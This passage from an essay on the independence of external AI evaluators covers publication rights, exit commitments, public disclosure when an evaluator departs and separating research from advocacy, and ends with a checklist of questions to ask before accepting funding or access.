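A right to publish protects research only if the company has agreed to it. In its principles, SecureBio says that AI developers have no authority to redact its results to hide unfavourable findings. But Anthropic currently has to approve SecureBio's report before publication, so it could still hide those findings by refusing. A researcher should put the right to publish in the contract, along with a deadline for the company's comments and a narrow list of what it may remove. The contract should also let the researcher say what is missing and whether it affects the conclusions. Otherwise a company can hide an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret, or delay publication until the model is obsolete.

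Companies are right to point out that publication has a drawback. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, warns that companies may examine themselves less rigorously if they are pressed to open their internal evaluations to outsiders. One solution is to let a company keep its early internal tests private but give outside evaluators the right to publish their own results.

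People who state in advance when they will leave are less likely to accept one small compromise after another. An evaluator could announce, for example, that it will stop working with a company that blocks a finding or withholds records twice. The evaluator can still get around this condition by deciding that the second refusal was a misunderstanding, or by rewriting it when it becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. This is harder if someone outside the evaluator's organisation decides whether the condition has been met.

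The departure should also be public. When an American listed company changes its auditor, it must announce this within four business days, say whether the auditor resigned and describe any serious disagreements. The auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. METR's Frontier Risk Report allowed companies to leave without public notice. An evaluator could prevent this by announcing each assessment when it starts, so that readers would notice if no report followed.

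Finally, an organisation can put its research and its campaigning in separate bodies. This makes it harder for a company to punish the researchers for the campaigners' attacks, and it lets readers judge the research without wondering which bill it was meant to support. American tax law is another reason to separate them, because it limits how much lobbying ordinary charities can do. The Center for AI Safety, for example, has a separate Action Fund for political work. Separation gives little protection if both bodies have the same director, donors and office, because a company can still threaten one to influence the other. There is little evidence on whether separation works, and it can leave campaigners without technical advice when they need it.

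### What to ask before accepting an offer

An organisation or researcher considering money, access or a post from a company or government should be able to answer these questions in writing:

- If the offer ended tomorrow, who would lose their job, and how many months would the reserve last?
- What share of income would come from this source, including free services and gifts from its shareholders?
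- Who chose the question, and would the funder still pay if the answer were embarrassing?
- Who can delay, change or stop publication, and may the researcher say that this happened?
- Does anyone on the project own shares in the company or its rivals, or hope to work for them?
- Which event would make the organisation leave, who outside it will judge whether that event has happened, and will the public hear about it?
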